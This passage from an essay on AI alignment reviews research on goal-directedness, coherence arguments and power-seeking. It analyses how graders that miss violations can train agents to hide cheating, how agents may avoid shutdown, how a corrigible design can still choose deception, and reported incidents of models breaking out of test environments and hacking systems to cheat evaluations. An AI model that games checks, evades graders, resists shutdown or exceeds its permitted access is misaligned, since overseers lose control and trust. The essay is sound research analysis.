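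Physical limits on storage rule out nearly all policies over long histories, but they still allow pointless behaviour. Some people have objected that nobody could build an agent with a truly random policy, because at 270 steps the list of choices would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Shah replies that a twitching robot is easy to build. A pseudo-random number generator also fits into a few lines of code and can produce presses that look random for as long as anyone would watch.

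Shah did expect an agent that contained an explicit utility function and maximised it to usually pursue goals, because a function must be fairly simple for an agent to represent it explicitly, and simple functions seem especially likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. But that is a claim about the agent's internals rather than its behaviour.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepted Shah's central argument but thought he was wrong to aim it at Yudkowsky, since she too read Yudkowsky as starting with an agent that already has goals. She also argued that goal-directedness comes in types and degrees. A system that keeps learning what its user wants may have no fixed preferences and still make long-term plans in the physical world. She compared trying to understand such weakly goal-directed systems before strongly goal-directed ones to trying to understand molecules before atoms.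 If she is right that goal-directedness comes in degrees, the natural next step is to measure it.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already given a numerical version of Fernandez's suggestion that a system is goal-directed when a maximiser is the best model of it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing by its mechanism from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a vast list of numbers, so it is much shorter to say that it wants to win at Go.

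Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis is a rule that gives the system's next action directly from what it has perceived and done. An "agent" hypothesis is a utility function, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it and slips at some unknown rate. Devices as a group and agents as a group each start with half of the probability, which the observer then divides among the particular devices and goals. In the general theory, shorter hypotheses get more weight, by the same halving rule as in the previous section. If D is the weighted average probability that the devices gave to the observed actions, and G is the same for the agents, then

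P(agent | observed actions) = G / (G + D).

They tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to their last move and the type of square in front of them, which allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agents could have only four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative logarithms of D and G, so lower is better.

| What the system did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
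|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of the shortest 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with 92% probability |

In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. The agent score was 92.1 when the goal had to stay the same throughout, against 64.5 for the devices. When the experimenters allowed the goal to change partway, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed, so whether the system counts as an agent depends on which goals the experimenters include.

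These four goals concern only where the system is. The general theory also allows utility functions over whole action-observation histories, and the triviality problem applies again to those. Orseau and colleagues note that a device can contain an interpreter that works out what an agent would do, so redescribing an agent as a device adds only the length of the interpreter to the description. Shah's construction turns deterministic devices into agents and adds a similar fixed length. If only length counts, the shortest agent description and the shortest device description of a deterministic system therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long we watch it.

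They suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But an agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function. This could work, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. In the balloon experiments, the short list of goals limits the possible utility functions, which a penalty would otherwise have to do.

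### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal's predictions with random guessing. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence. At each level, they model the agent as choosing as randomly as it can while still achieving that level of expected utility. In the environments they study, this produces a family of policies π_β, where β is 0 for an agent that acts at random and grows as the agent gets better at choosing. The score is

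MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/number of available actions))].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The logarithms are natural ones.

Their example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an average log probability of log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

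When we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score for any utility function over a chosen set of outcomes. In the switch example, there are eight sequences of presses, and any such function gives the same utility to sequences that lead to the same outcome. If an agent always makes the same three presses, the best model of it therefore spreads its probability evenly over the n sequences that lead to its outcome, and the score is log(8/n).

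| What the utility function may score | Agent that presses 0, 0, 0 | Agent that presses 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final screens | log(8/4) = 0.69 | log(8/2) = 1.39 |
| Observation histories | log(8/4) = 0.69 | log(8/1) = 2.08 |
| Action-observation histories | log(8/1) = 2.08 | log(8/1) = 2.08 |

In the last row, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. To get round this, they score only things other than the system's actions, such as states of the environment. The middle row shows a limit of this approach. The screen displays each press after "on", so any agent that presses 1 first gets the maximum score for its observation history, even if its later presses are arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues mention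 penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, but MEG doesn't include such a penalty.

They also tested MEG on a small grid with a cliff along the top, where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. When they enlarged the target area, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed higher when they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted those squares in particular.

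That result matters for predicting new behaviour. If someone blocked the nearest squares, an agent that wanted any target square would go to another one, while an agent that wanted only those squares might not. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those situations might separate a true goal from one that happened to fit, but they leave this for later work.

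### Goals and mistakes

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69 for wanting cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and it is related to a much larger problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer who knows a person's entire policy could work out what the person wants. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's goals into actions.

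Suppose that someone in the switch example always presses 0. She may want to press 0 and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to avoid pressing 0 and reliably pick the worst available action. Or she may want nothing and press 0 out of habit. All three accounts fit everything she does and would do, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't show which account is true. Running the planner on the reward in the shortest combination that produces the person's policy gives that policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three accounts above. (The reward in the first account is the one Shah uses.) All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length in any reasonable programming language. Any sensible account of what she wants also has an opposite of almost the same length, which reverses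 both the reward and the planner.

They also conjecture that sensible accounts are longer than these degenerate ones. Human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people want has to specify which part of such behaviour is a mistake and how large the mistake is.

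The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour in the same environment, because every account gives the same policy. But the accounts give different predictions about what would happen if the planner improved. If the woman wanted to press 0, she would carry on, but if she wanted to avoid it, she would change to 1. Instrumental convergence is mostly a forecast about systems more capable than the ones we can observe, so it requires separating goals from competence. Limiting ourselves to short utility functions is not enough to separate them. Orseau and colleagues get definite answers partly because they assume that agents make mistakes at random, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer needs some assumption of this kind.

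### What language models say they prefer

Researchers have also measured consistency in trained language models, where the meaning of the results depends on which outcomes are compared. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. One was "You receive a pet parrot", and another described AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 language models choose between pairs of these descriptions. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often a model chose each.

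They then fitted a random utility model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for instance, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A language model can fail this test. If it chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, like Maurice's holidays. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. The fitted utility model uses 1,000 numbers to describe choices across 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, so it compresses the data. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, again more accurately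 in larger models.

The outcomes here are described states of the world and don't include the model's own answers. If the utility function could also score the answers, it could fit any pattern of replies. The experiment's weakness is that a language model gives up nothing by choosing between two sentences. To see whether the preferences affected anything else, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the fitted utilities are connected to the models' answers to open questions, but it doesn't show that the models would pursue a goal over weeks of work.

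Two of their other results bear more directly on instrumental convergence. They wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely the value it placed on a starting situation matched the chance of a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to value some things as means. Yet the models only moderately liked outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, and this preference didn't grow with capability. More capable models tended to dislike coercive power more. Consistent preferences over states of the world therefore didn't bring a growing preference for power, at least in the models that existed in early 2025.

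### Failing in a different way each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that AI systems become less coherent as they tackle longer tasks. They measured something else. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

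The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

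In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to each question reduced the variance, as expected from statistical theory. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

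Critics quickly objected to the word "incoherence". The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the technical definition uninteresting and says the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. In the comments, members of the research team conceded that the word had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. But they maintained that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors was extremely robust, and they revised the text to clarify what they had measured.

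A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose a software repair has to pass one test, and a model's repairs pass it with probability q. The error is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is q. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.9. On a single test, a more "incoherent" model in this sense is just a more reliable one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues more generally that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, because their results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models. But my calculation would not easily explain why longer answers were more incoherent at equal accuracy, so that finding deserves more weight than the one about size.

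The study scores outcomes against a target that the researchers fixed in advance, such as the correct answer or a full set of passed tests, so the measure doesn't show whether some other goal would fit the errors better. For example, a saboteur might break one of ten tests in every repair, picking the test at random each time. Each test would pass 90% of the time, so the saboteur's error-incoherence would be 0.9 even though its aim never changed. The results also don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank described states of the world consistently and still be erratic on long tasks.

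### What an optimal policy reveals about the world

A short goal can explain a long policy because the environment supplies the missing detail. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much detail that is. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, in which the agent always knows the current state and its policy depends only on that state. An observer knows the reward function but has no idea what the actions do, and so treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. They prove that this provides exactly

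n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment, for any reward function over states that isn't constant. With three states and two actions, it is 3 bits.

The proof considers all mⁿ deterministic policies. If one policy is best in some environment, swapping the consequences of its actions with those of another policy's actions wherever the two differ gives an environment where the other policy is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties are so rare that they don't matter. Learning which of the mⁿ equally likely policies is optimal gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

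Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions to future work, but Shah's construction shows that their result doesn't hold in general for such rewards. Their proof fails because swapping the consequences of two actions doesn't swap the rewards attached to the actions. The policy Shah starts from is optimal in every environment, so we learn nothing about the world from knowing that it is optimal.

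A utility function can also partly explain behaviour and partly restate it. The more an agent cares about its actions for their own sake, the less its behaviour depends on what the world is like. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two buttons, each producing a prize worth 1 with an unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent cares only about the prize, its choice gives 1 bit of information about the buttons. If it also gets 0.5 for pressing the left button, it presses the right one only when that button's chance of a prize is more than 0.5 higher, which happens one time in eight. Its choice then gives about 0.54 bits on average. With a bonus of 1, it always presses left, so its choice gives no information.

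Because the shares are equal, each of these policies is the best one in some environment, whichever non-constant reward over states we choose. An observer who may attribute any beliefs to the agent can therefore explain any of these policies by attributing any of these rewards to it as a goal. This is a precise version of Ngo's worry about beliefs. Leaving actions out of the utility function gives it content only if we also limit what the agent may believe about the consequences of its actions.

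## Which preferences over histories training produces

Training influences what an AI system comes to want, so its preferences aren't drawn at random from a list of utility functions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, therefore splits the argument for power-seeking into two parts. The first gives a reason to expect a system to care about outcomes. The second holds that a highly capable system that cares about outcomes will have instrumental reasons to seek power. Byrnes takes Shah's construction to show that the second part isn't enough alone, because a system could perfectly satisfy some desires, such as a desire to ignore the future and act at random, without gaining any power.

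*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) illustrates the gap with Yudkowsky's pizza customer, who pays a penny for each swap and ends up with the original pizza. This is foolish if the customer cares which pizza they eat. But if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the pennies buy something they want.

Outcome-based preferences depend only on results, such as which pizza a customer gets. Process-based preferences depend at least partly on the actions that lead to the result, as when the customer enjoys the ordering itself. Byrnes draws a similar line using time, asking whether an agent judges a plan only by the state of the world after the plan is over, ideally long after, or also by what happens along the way.

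### Selection against going in circles

Yudkowsky replied to Shah's essay more than seven years after it appeared. His comment mentions a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the break-in on 21 July 2026 in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, so he almost certainly wrote the comment after that date.

He thought that Shah had missed how the argument works. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later results will give low scores to circular strategies, such as paying a penny for each of three fruit trades and ending up with the original fruit. Training will therefore remove them. Evolution did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they rank what they want. A system could in theory overwhelmingly prefer histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

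Byrnes answered that this was a perfectly good argument for the first part. According to the argument, developers will keep training systems on long tasks with checkable results, and such training favours systems that are good at steering towards results. But this is a claim about training, whereas coherence arguments, as people usually use the term, start with an agent that already has preferences and acts skilfully on them. Another commenter objected that "coherence argument" covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that a narrow definition makes them easy to caricature.

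This disagreement is partly about a word, but the distinction matters because the two parts need different evidence. We can prove mathematically what follows if a system cares about outcomes, but we can learn whether it does only from facts about training.

Training also removes circular trading only when it lowers the agent's score. If the score is the money the agent holds at the end of the day, each round of fruit trading lowers it by three cents, so training discourages the habit. If the score depends only on whether the agent wrote a correct report, the trades don't affect it and the habit can survive. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against odd behavior that lowers reward in situations like those in training. It is much weaker against a preference about actions that doesn't affect reward there, or that raises it. A preference for telling the truth may be one of these if the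 graders punish lies.

Byrnes gave the example of a pretend stock market in a class of unruly teenagers. They love making prices briefly match their favourite numbers, like 69 and 666, and don't care about finishing with lots of fake money. They pass up obvious profits, and no coherence theorem rules this out. The other commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to students who wanted profits. That seems right about the market, and it supports Yudkowsky's point about selection. But the reply works because traders who lose money also lose influence, and whether training does something similar depends on what the graders reward.

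### Outcome and process grading

An outcome grader scores only the result of a run, for example by checking an answer or running a program's tests. A process grader also scores the steps. Suppose an agent has to add up twelve monthly sales figures, and its instructions forbid it to open a file containing the answer.

| | First transcript | Second transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | opens the sales file | opens the sales file |
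| Step 2 | adds up the twelve figures | opens the forbidden answer file |
| Step 3 | reports 4,310 | reports 4,310 |
| Outcome grader's score | 1 | 1 |
| Process grader's score | 1 | 0 |

The outcome grader can't tell the transcripts apart, so one might expect it to be neutral about opening the file. It is neutral only if both methods work equally often. Let p be the chance that the agent opens the file, F the average score when it does, and H the average score when it doesn't. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, where a single number θ sets the odds of opening the file, the average change in θ is proportional to

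p(1 − p)(F − H).

If the agent gets the sum right only 60% of the time, while the file is always right, then F − H is 0.4. Training pushes the agent towards using the file, even though the grader would have given full marks to an honest correct answer.

A process grader reverses the push only if it catches enough violations. Suppose it catches a fraction q of them and scores those runs 0. F is then 1 − q, so training discourages opening the file only if the grader catches more than 40% of violations. Now suppose the agent sometimes copies the file under an innocent name before reading it, and the grader catches this only 5% of the time, so the average score for this method is 0.95. Training then discourages opening the file directly and encourages copying it first.

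In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a reward based on judging behaviour can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". He expects powerful reinforcement learning agents to learn the second. The calculation supports this expectation when graders miss some violations. If they catch every violation in training, both lessons receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

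### Many preferences fit the same scores

Suppose the process grader did catch everything, so the trained agent always adds up the figures and nearly always gets them right. Several preferences would explain this behaviour equally well, but they would lead to different behaviour in a new setting where the agent can read the answer file and nobody is checking.

| What the agent might want | What it does when nobody is checking |
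|---|---|
| correct answers, reached by permitted steps | adds up the figures |
| correct answers, without getting caught cheating | opens the file if that is more reliable |
| a high score | looks for some way to affect a score, if there is one |
| nothing in particular, but it has a habit of adding | adds up the figures |

The preferences in the first and last rows lead to the same behavior here, but to different behavior if someone offers the agent a better permitted method. Process grading therefore rules out some preferences but leaves more than one. Outcome grading leaves even more, because it doesn't rule out an agent that opens the file during training.

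The alignment researcher Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent to get more reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. In the usual methods, after a run with a high score, the training algorithm changes the network so that the actions in that run become more likely. The changes strengthen whatever computations produced those actions, and those computations needn't represent reward. An agent that learned to add up sales figures could therefore end up caring about sums, or about nothing, without ever representing its score.

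Turner's argument shows that one can't infer a trained agent's utility function from the reward function. The agent may still want reward, since wanting reward is also a good way to get it. But writing down an outcome-based reward doesn't guarantee an agent with outcome-based preferences, which matters for the triviality objection.

*Foom & Doom 2* describes a related gap in the type of AI that Byrnes expects to follow language models, one that learns continuously, as people do. Such an agent would choose plans using its own learned estimate of how good they are. Experience would pull this estimate towards the real reward, so most mistakes would correct themselves soon after the agent acted on them. Byrnes gives two exceptions. The first is an irreversible action, such as the agent copying itself to another computer, where the correction comes too late. The second is an experience that the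 agent deliberately avoids, as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Many of the actions that worry people about instrumental convergence are irreversible, so continuous learning would correct the agent too late to prevent them.

### Do the theorems survive training?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extend the counting arguments to trained agents. They define the "training-compatible goal set" as the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns a random goal from this set, and then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

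Training fixes the values only of situations the agent has met. One can therefore shuffle the values of unfamiliar states and still fit the training rewards perfectly, so Turner's orbit argument applies to those states. Suppose an agent trained only on sales figures meets the switch example. If no two final screens have equal utility, two thirds of the goals that score final screens favour "on", the same share as without training.

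In the new situation, the outcomes of both "on" and "off" have to be unfamiliar. Suppose instead that training always began with the machine on, and taught the agent to value a final 1 at 1 and a final 0 at 0. Only the value of the blank screen is still open. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, "on" and "off" are equally likely to be best. If it can't be higher than 1, "on" is almost certain to be best. Training has fixed the best result available after "on" at 1, so which action is more likely to be best depends on how high we think the blank screen's value could be.

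If we allow process-based preferences, the compatible goals can score whole action-observation histories. None of these histories appeared in the sales training, so the shares are the same as before. Half of the goals favour "on" if the agent keeps pressing buttons after "off", and 4/5 do if "off" ends the episode. Krakovna and Kramár's argument therefore holds for real shutdown, but not for an agent that loses its influence and keeps acting.

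The weakest assumption in the argument is that training draws at random from the compatible goals. Many of these goals treat sales figures the same way but rank everything else bizarrely, and real training is almost certainly not equally likely to produce each of them. If training tends to produce an agent that still respects people's instructions in new situations, the agent may accept shutdown even though most compatible goals would favour avoiding it.

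In their work on retargetability, Turner and Tadepalli drop a different assumption, that agents are optimal. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function it is trained on, changes the results it brings about. If Turner's swaps redirect a procedure in the switch example as they would an optimal agent, the procedure chooses "on" for at least twice as many settings as "off", however it works inside.

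Imagine a training method that succeeds 70% of the time at producing an agent that gets the intended final screen, and otherwise produces an agent that makes its first press at random. For evenly shuffled rewards over the three screens, the chance of "on" is

0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 ≈ 62%.

Unreliable training weakens the tendency without removing it. But if people can reward whole sequences of presses, and the presses continue after "off", every setting that leads to "on" has a matching setting that leads to "off", so each has a 50% chance however good the training is. The retargetability argument works well for imperfect agents, but like the earlier theorems it requires an assumption about which rewards are possible.

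Counting settings has one advantage over counting goals inside an agent, because the settings are rewards that developers choose and we can look at those. Developers reward correct proofs, working software and satisfied customers, and hardly ever arbitrary sequences of button presses. The outcome-based version of the theorem is therefore more relevant than the action-based version, although developers do not choose evenly among the possible outcomes either.

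### How an AI system does impressive things

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues from what AI systems can accomplish rather than from counting. He begins with the fact that most things, such as clods of earth, accomplish nothing impressive. If an AI system can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science, something must explain how it finds the right actions, because random ones would almost never work. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, or it imitates people who already know what to do.

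The first explanation leads to what Byrnes calls ruthlessness. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms raise a score by any means available, and researchers who worked with them in the 2010s got used to unintended results. One program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. He says these methods turn a mild aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which could mean drugging them.

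Imitation doesn't have this effect, because most of the people being copied aren't ruthless. Language models first learn to predict text and then produce the text they predict. Byrnes contrasts this with a person who sees someone queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but won't join unless they want some or like to fit in. A language model that learns what people write in a given situation will write the same thing, without needing a motive.

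He claims language models get about 99% of their abilities from imitation. He explains the figure by guessing how likely a model is to produce a difficult proof at each stage of training.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof (Byrnes's guess) |
|---|---|
| before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| after learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| after training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| after training on checkable answers | 30% |

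By his numbers, learning to predict text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. This measure can mislead, because writing a proof takes a great many bits, while choosing between doing the sum and opening the answer file takes only one. The later stages of training could therefore supply a tiny part of a model's ability and still determine how it uses the rest.

Byrnes seems to accept this, because he worries about the last stage. He divides a model's behaviour after text prediction into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on feedback mostly removes the third kind, but it can't distinguish the first two, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checkable answers selects for success by any means, and he thinks this increases the share of the second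 kind. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones did. Some of this may come from training tasks that models could pass by cheating, and developers can fix those tasks.

He then argues that superintelligent AI will be ruthless, whichever way it arrives, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. If language models go on relying mainly on imitation, he thinks they can't get far beyond what people already know, and some other type of AI will. If language models do get that far, he thinks it will be because someone gave outcome-seeking a much bigger role in them.

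His test case is a sealed virtual world where millions of language models run for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they build new sciences, as people did after the Stone Age. The models need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He expects errors to pile up if they keep whatever seems right. If they instead keep what works, the influence of human text fades over the centuries, and their behaviour comes to depend on selection for results.

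A reader of the essay raised two good objections. First, developers use more and more reinforcement learning, so evidence about where older models got their abilities goes out of date quickly. Second, people invented writing and science while pursuing outcomes, but most of them also had social instincts, and a system that imitated people well enough, including the way they learn, might do the same. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to subjects outside their training data. The reader thought some combination of imitation, reinforcement learning and memory could probably succeed in the box, though developers would likely make it ruthless by accident.

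Byrnes's argument seems to give strong reason to expect that very capable systems will care about outcomes to some degree. It is hard to see how a system could run a company for years without steering towards results. The reader's second objection is to a weaker step, from caring about outcomes to caring about almost nothing else.

### Caring only about outcomes

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes himself considers three arguments that advanced systems will have purely outcome-based preferences, and finds none of them conclusive.

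One argument is that systems that care only about outcomes will outcompete the rest. An agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about leaving people in control. But Byrnes expects a single system to get far ahead of its rivals, and such a system needs only enough concern for outcomes to stop competitors from appearing. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann didn't care purely about outcomes, yet a million sped-up copies of him could probably stop competitors from appearing. This reply depends on his forecast, because the pressure towards caring only about outcomes could be much stronger if many systems compete for a long time.

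Another argument is that as an agent reflects on itself, its preferences about outcomes will override its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this argument treats process-based preferences as rules that the agent resents and tries to evade. But someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to being one.

A commenter gave a better version, based on successors. An AI system that wants more people to live will build a successor that also wants this, since the successor will then help. A system that merely dislikes committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on the dislike. Similarly, a person who is disgusted by picking up insects may be happy for someone else to do it. Byrnes replied that people often feel responsible for what they build, and that if you make a robot that kills your friend, you have still been a bad friend. This seems right for some preferences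 but not others, so whether a process-based preference lasts may depend on exactly how training makes the agent understand it.

The last argument is that training selects for high reward, and an agent that pursues only high reward will get the most. Byrnes thinks this points to something "real and scary" because people nearly always base rewards on behaviour. He hopes to avoid the problem by basing rewards on something else, perhaps on what the agent is thinking. He believes the rewards behind human compassion work this way, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function.

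He originally attributed the expectation of pure outcome preferences to Yudkowsky, but added a caveat after the same commenter accused him of misreading Yudkowsky. The commenter said nobody believes that rational agents care only about the distant future, since people spend money on theme parks. Another reader thought that coherence arguments still work for preferences about several future times, or about a total over time. They begin to fail, in this reader's view, only when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about everything they lead to. The relative strength of the preferences then matters, as in Tarsney's case of an agent with both ordinary goals and tastes about its own actions. A process-based preference weakens the incentive to seek power only if it outweighs what power would bring.

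### Wanting paperclips and human control

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* sketches an agent with both kinds of preference. A corrigible agent, in Byrnes's sense, lets people switch it off or change its goals, and tries neither to prevent this nor to bring it about. His agent scores each plan it considers on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks the plan with the best combined score.

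The second idea covers the whole plan because an agent that only wanted people to be in control at the end could lock them up, gather power, and hand it over later. Someone pointed out that Turner had found more power-seeking for preferences over histories than for preferences over states. Turner's finding and Byrnes's argument are both correct, because Turner counted all the utility functions over observation histories, while Byrnes picked one that penalises taking power.

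The combined score depends on how well the agent recognises human control in strange cases. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the agent takes the average.

| Plan | Paperclips | Human control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask people for a factory | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| seize every factory | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| mislead people into handing over every factory | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The agent rejects open seizure but chooses deception, because under its concept of control, misled people are still mostly in charge. If it scored the deceptive plan at 0.5 for control, that plan's average would be 0.75 and the agent would ask for a factory instead. Byrnes acknowledges that concepts may break down in unusual situations, and suggests that the agent could mark down plans that involve such situations or ask people what they meant. He calls this an important, hard and open question.

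Another difficulty is that whether people can switch an AI system off depends on what *would* happen if they tried. Suppose the system's utility is 1 if nobody presses the off switch, 0.8 if someone presses it and the system shuts down, and 0 if someone presses it and the system stays on. The system will shut down when someone presses the switch, but it has a reason to talk people out of pressing it. Raising 0.8 to 1 removes that reason but gives the system no reason to leave people's choice alone, so a small benefit elsewhere could lead it to interfere. The designer's wish about the red and green lights was hard to express for the same reason.

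Byrnes proposes giving low scores to histories in which the system manipulates people. This helps because manipulation usually happens within a single history. But the approach depends on recognising manipulation, which training has to teach from examples that people could recognise themselves.

### Experiments on trained systems

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, tests for behaviour such as a model trying to copy itself when its task is to make money. The models trained directly by reinforcement learning showed more of this behaviour. That fits Byrnes's prediction, but the two groups also differ in ability and in how long they reason before answering. A cleaner test would compare two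 copies of the same model, one trained with each method.

Evidence from real incidents is less controlled but harder to dismiss as role-play. Kahn and Forlini reported OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Yudkowsky cited this as an example of what training for results produces. It is a good example because the break-in makes sense as a means to a better result but little sense as a habit. Someone could still write a utility function that values exactly that sequence of actions for its own sake, but nobody would have predicted the break-in from it.

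*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four other break-ins, in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. The models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. A strong preference for staying within permitted steps would have made the models stop and check. But the lack of concealment counts against the idea that they had simply learned not to get caught, at least in these four cases.

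*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested whether better values carry over from one situation to another. Older Claude models trained to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas almost entirely stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

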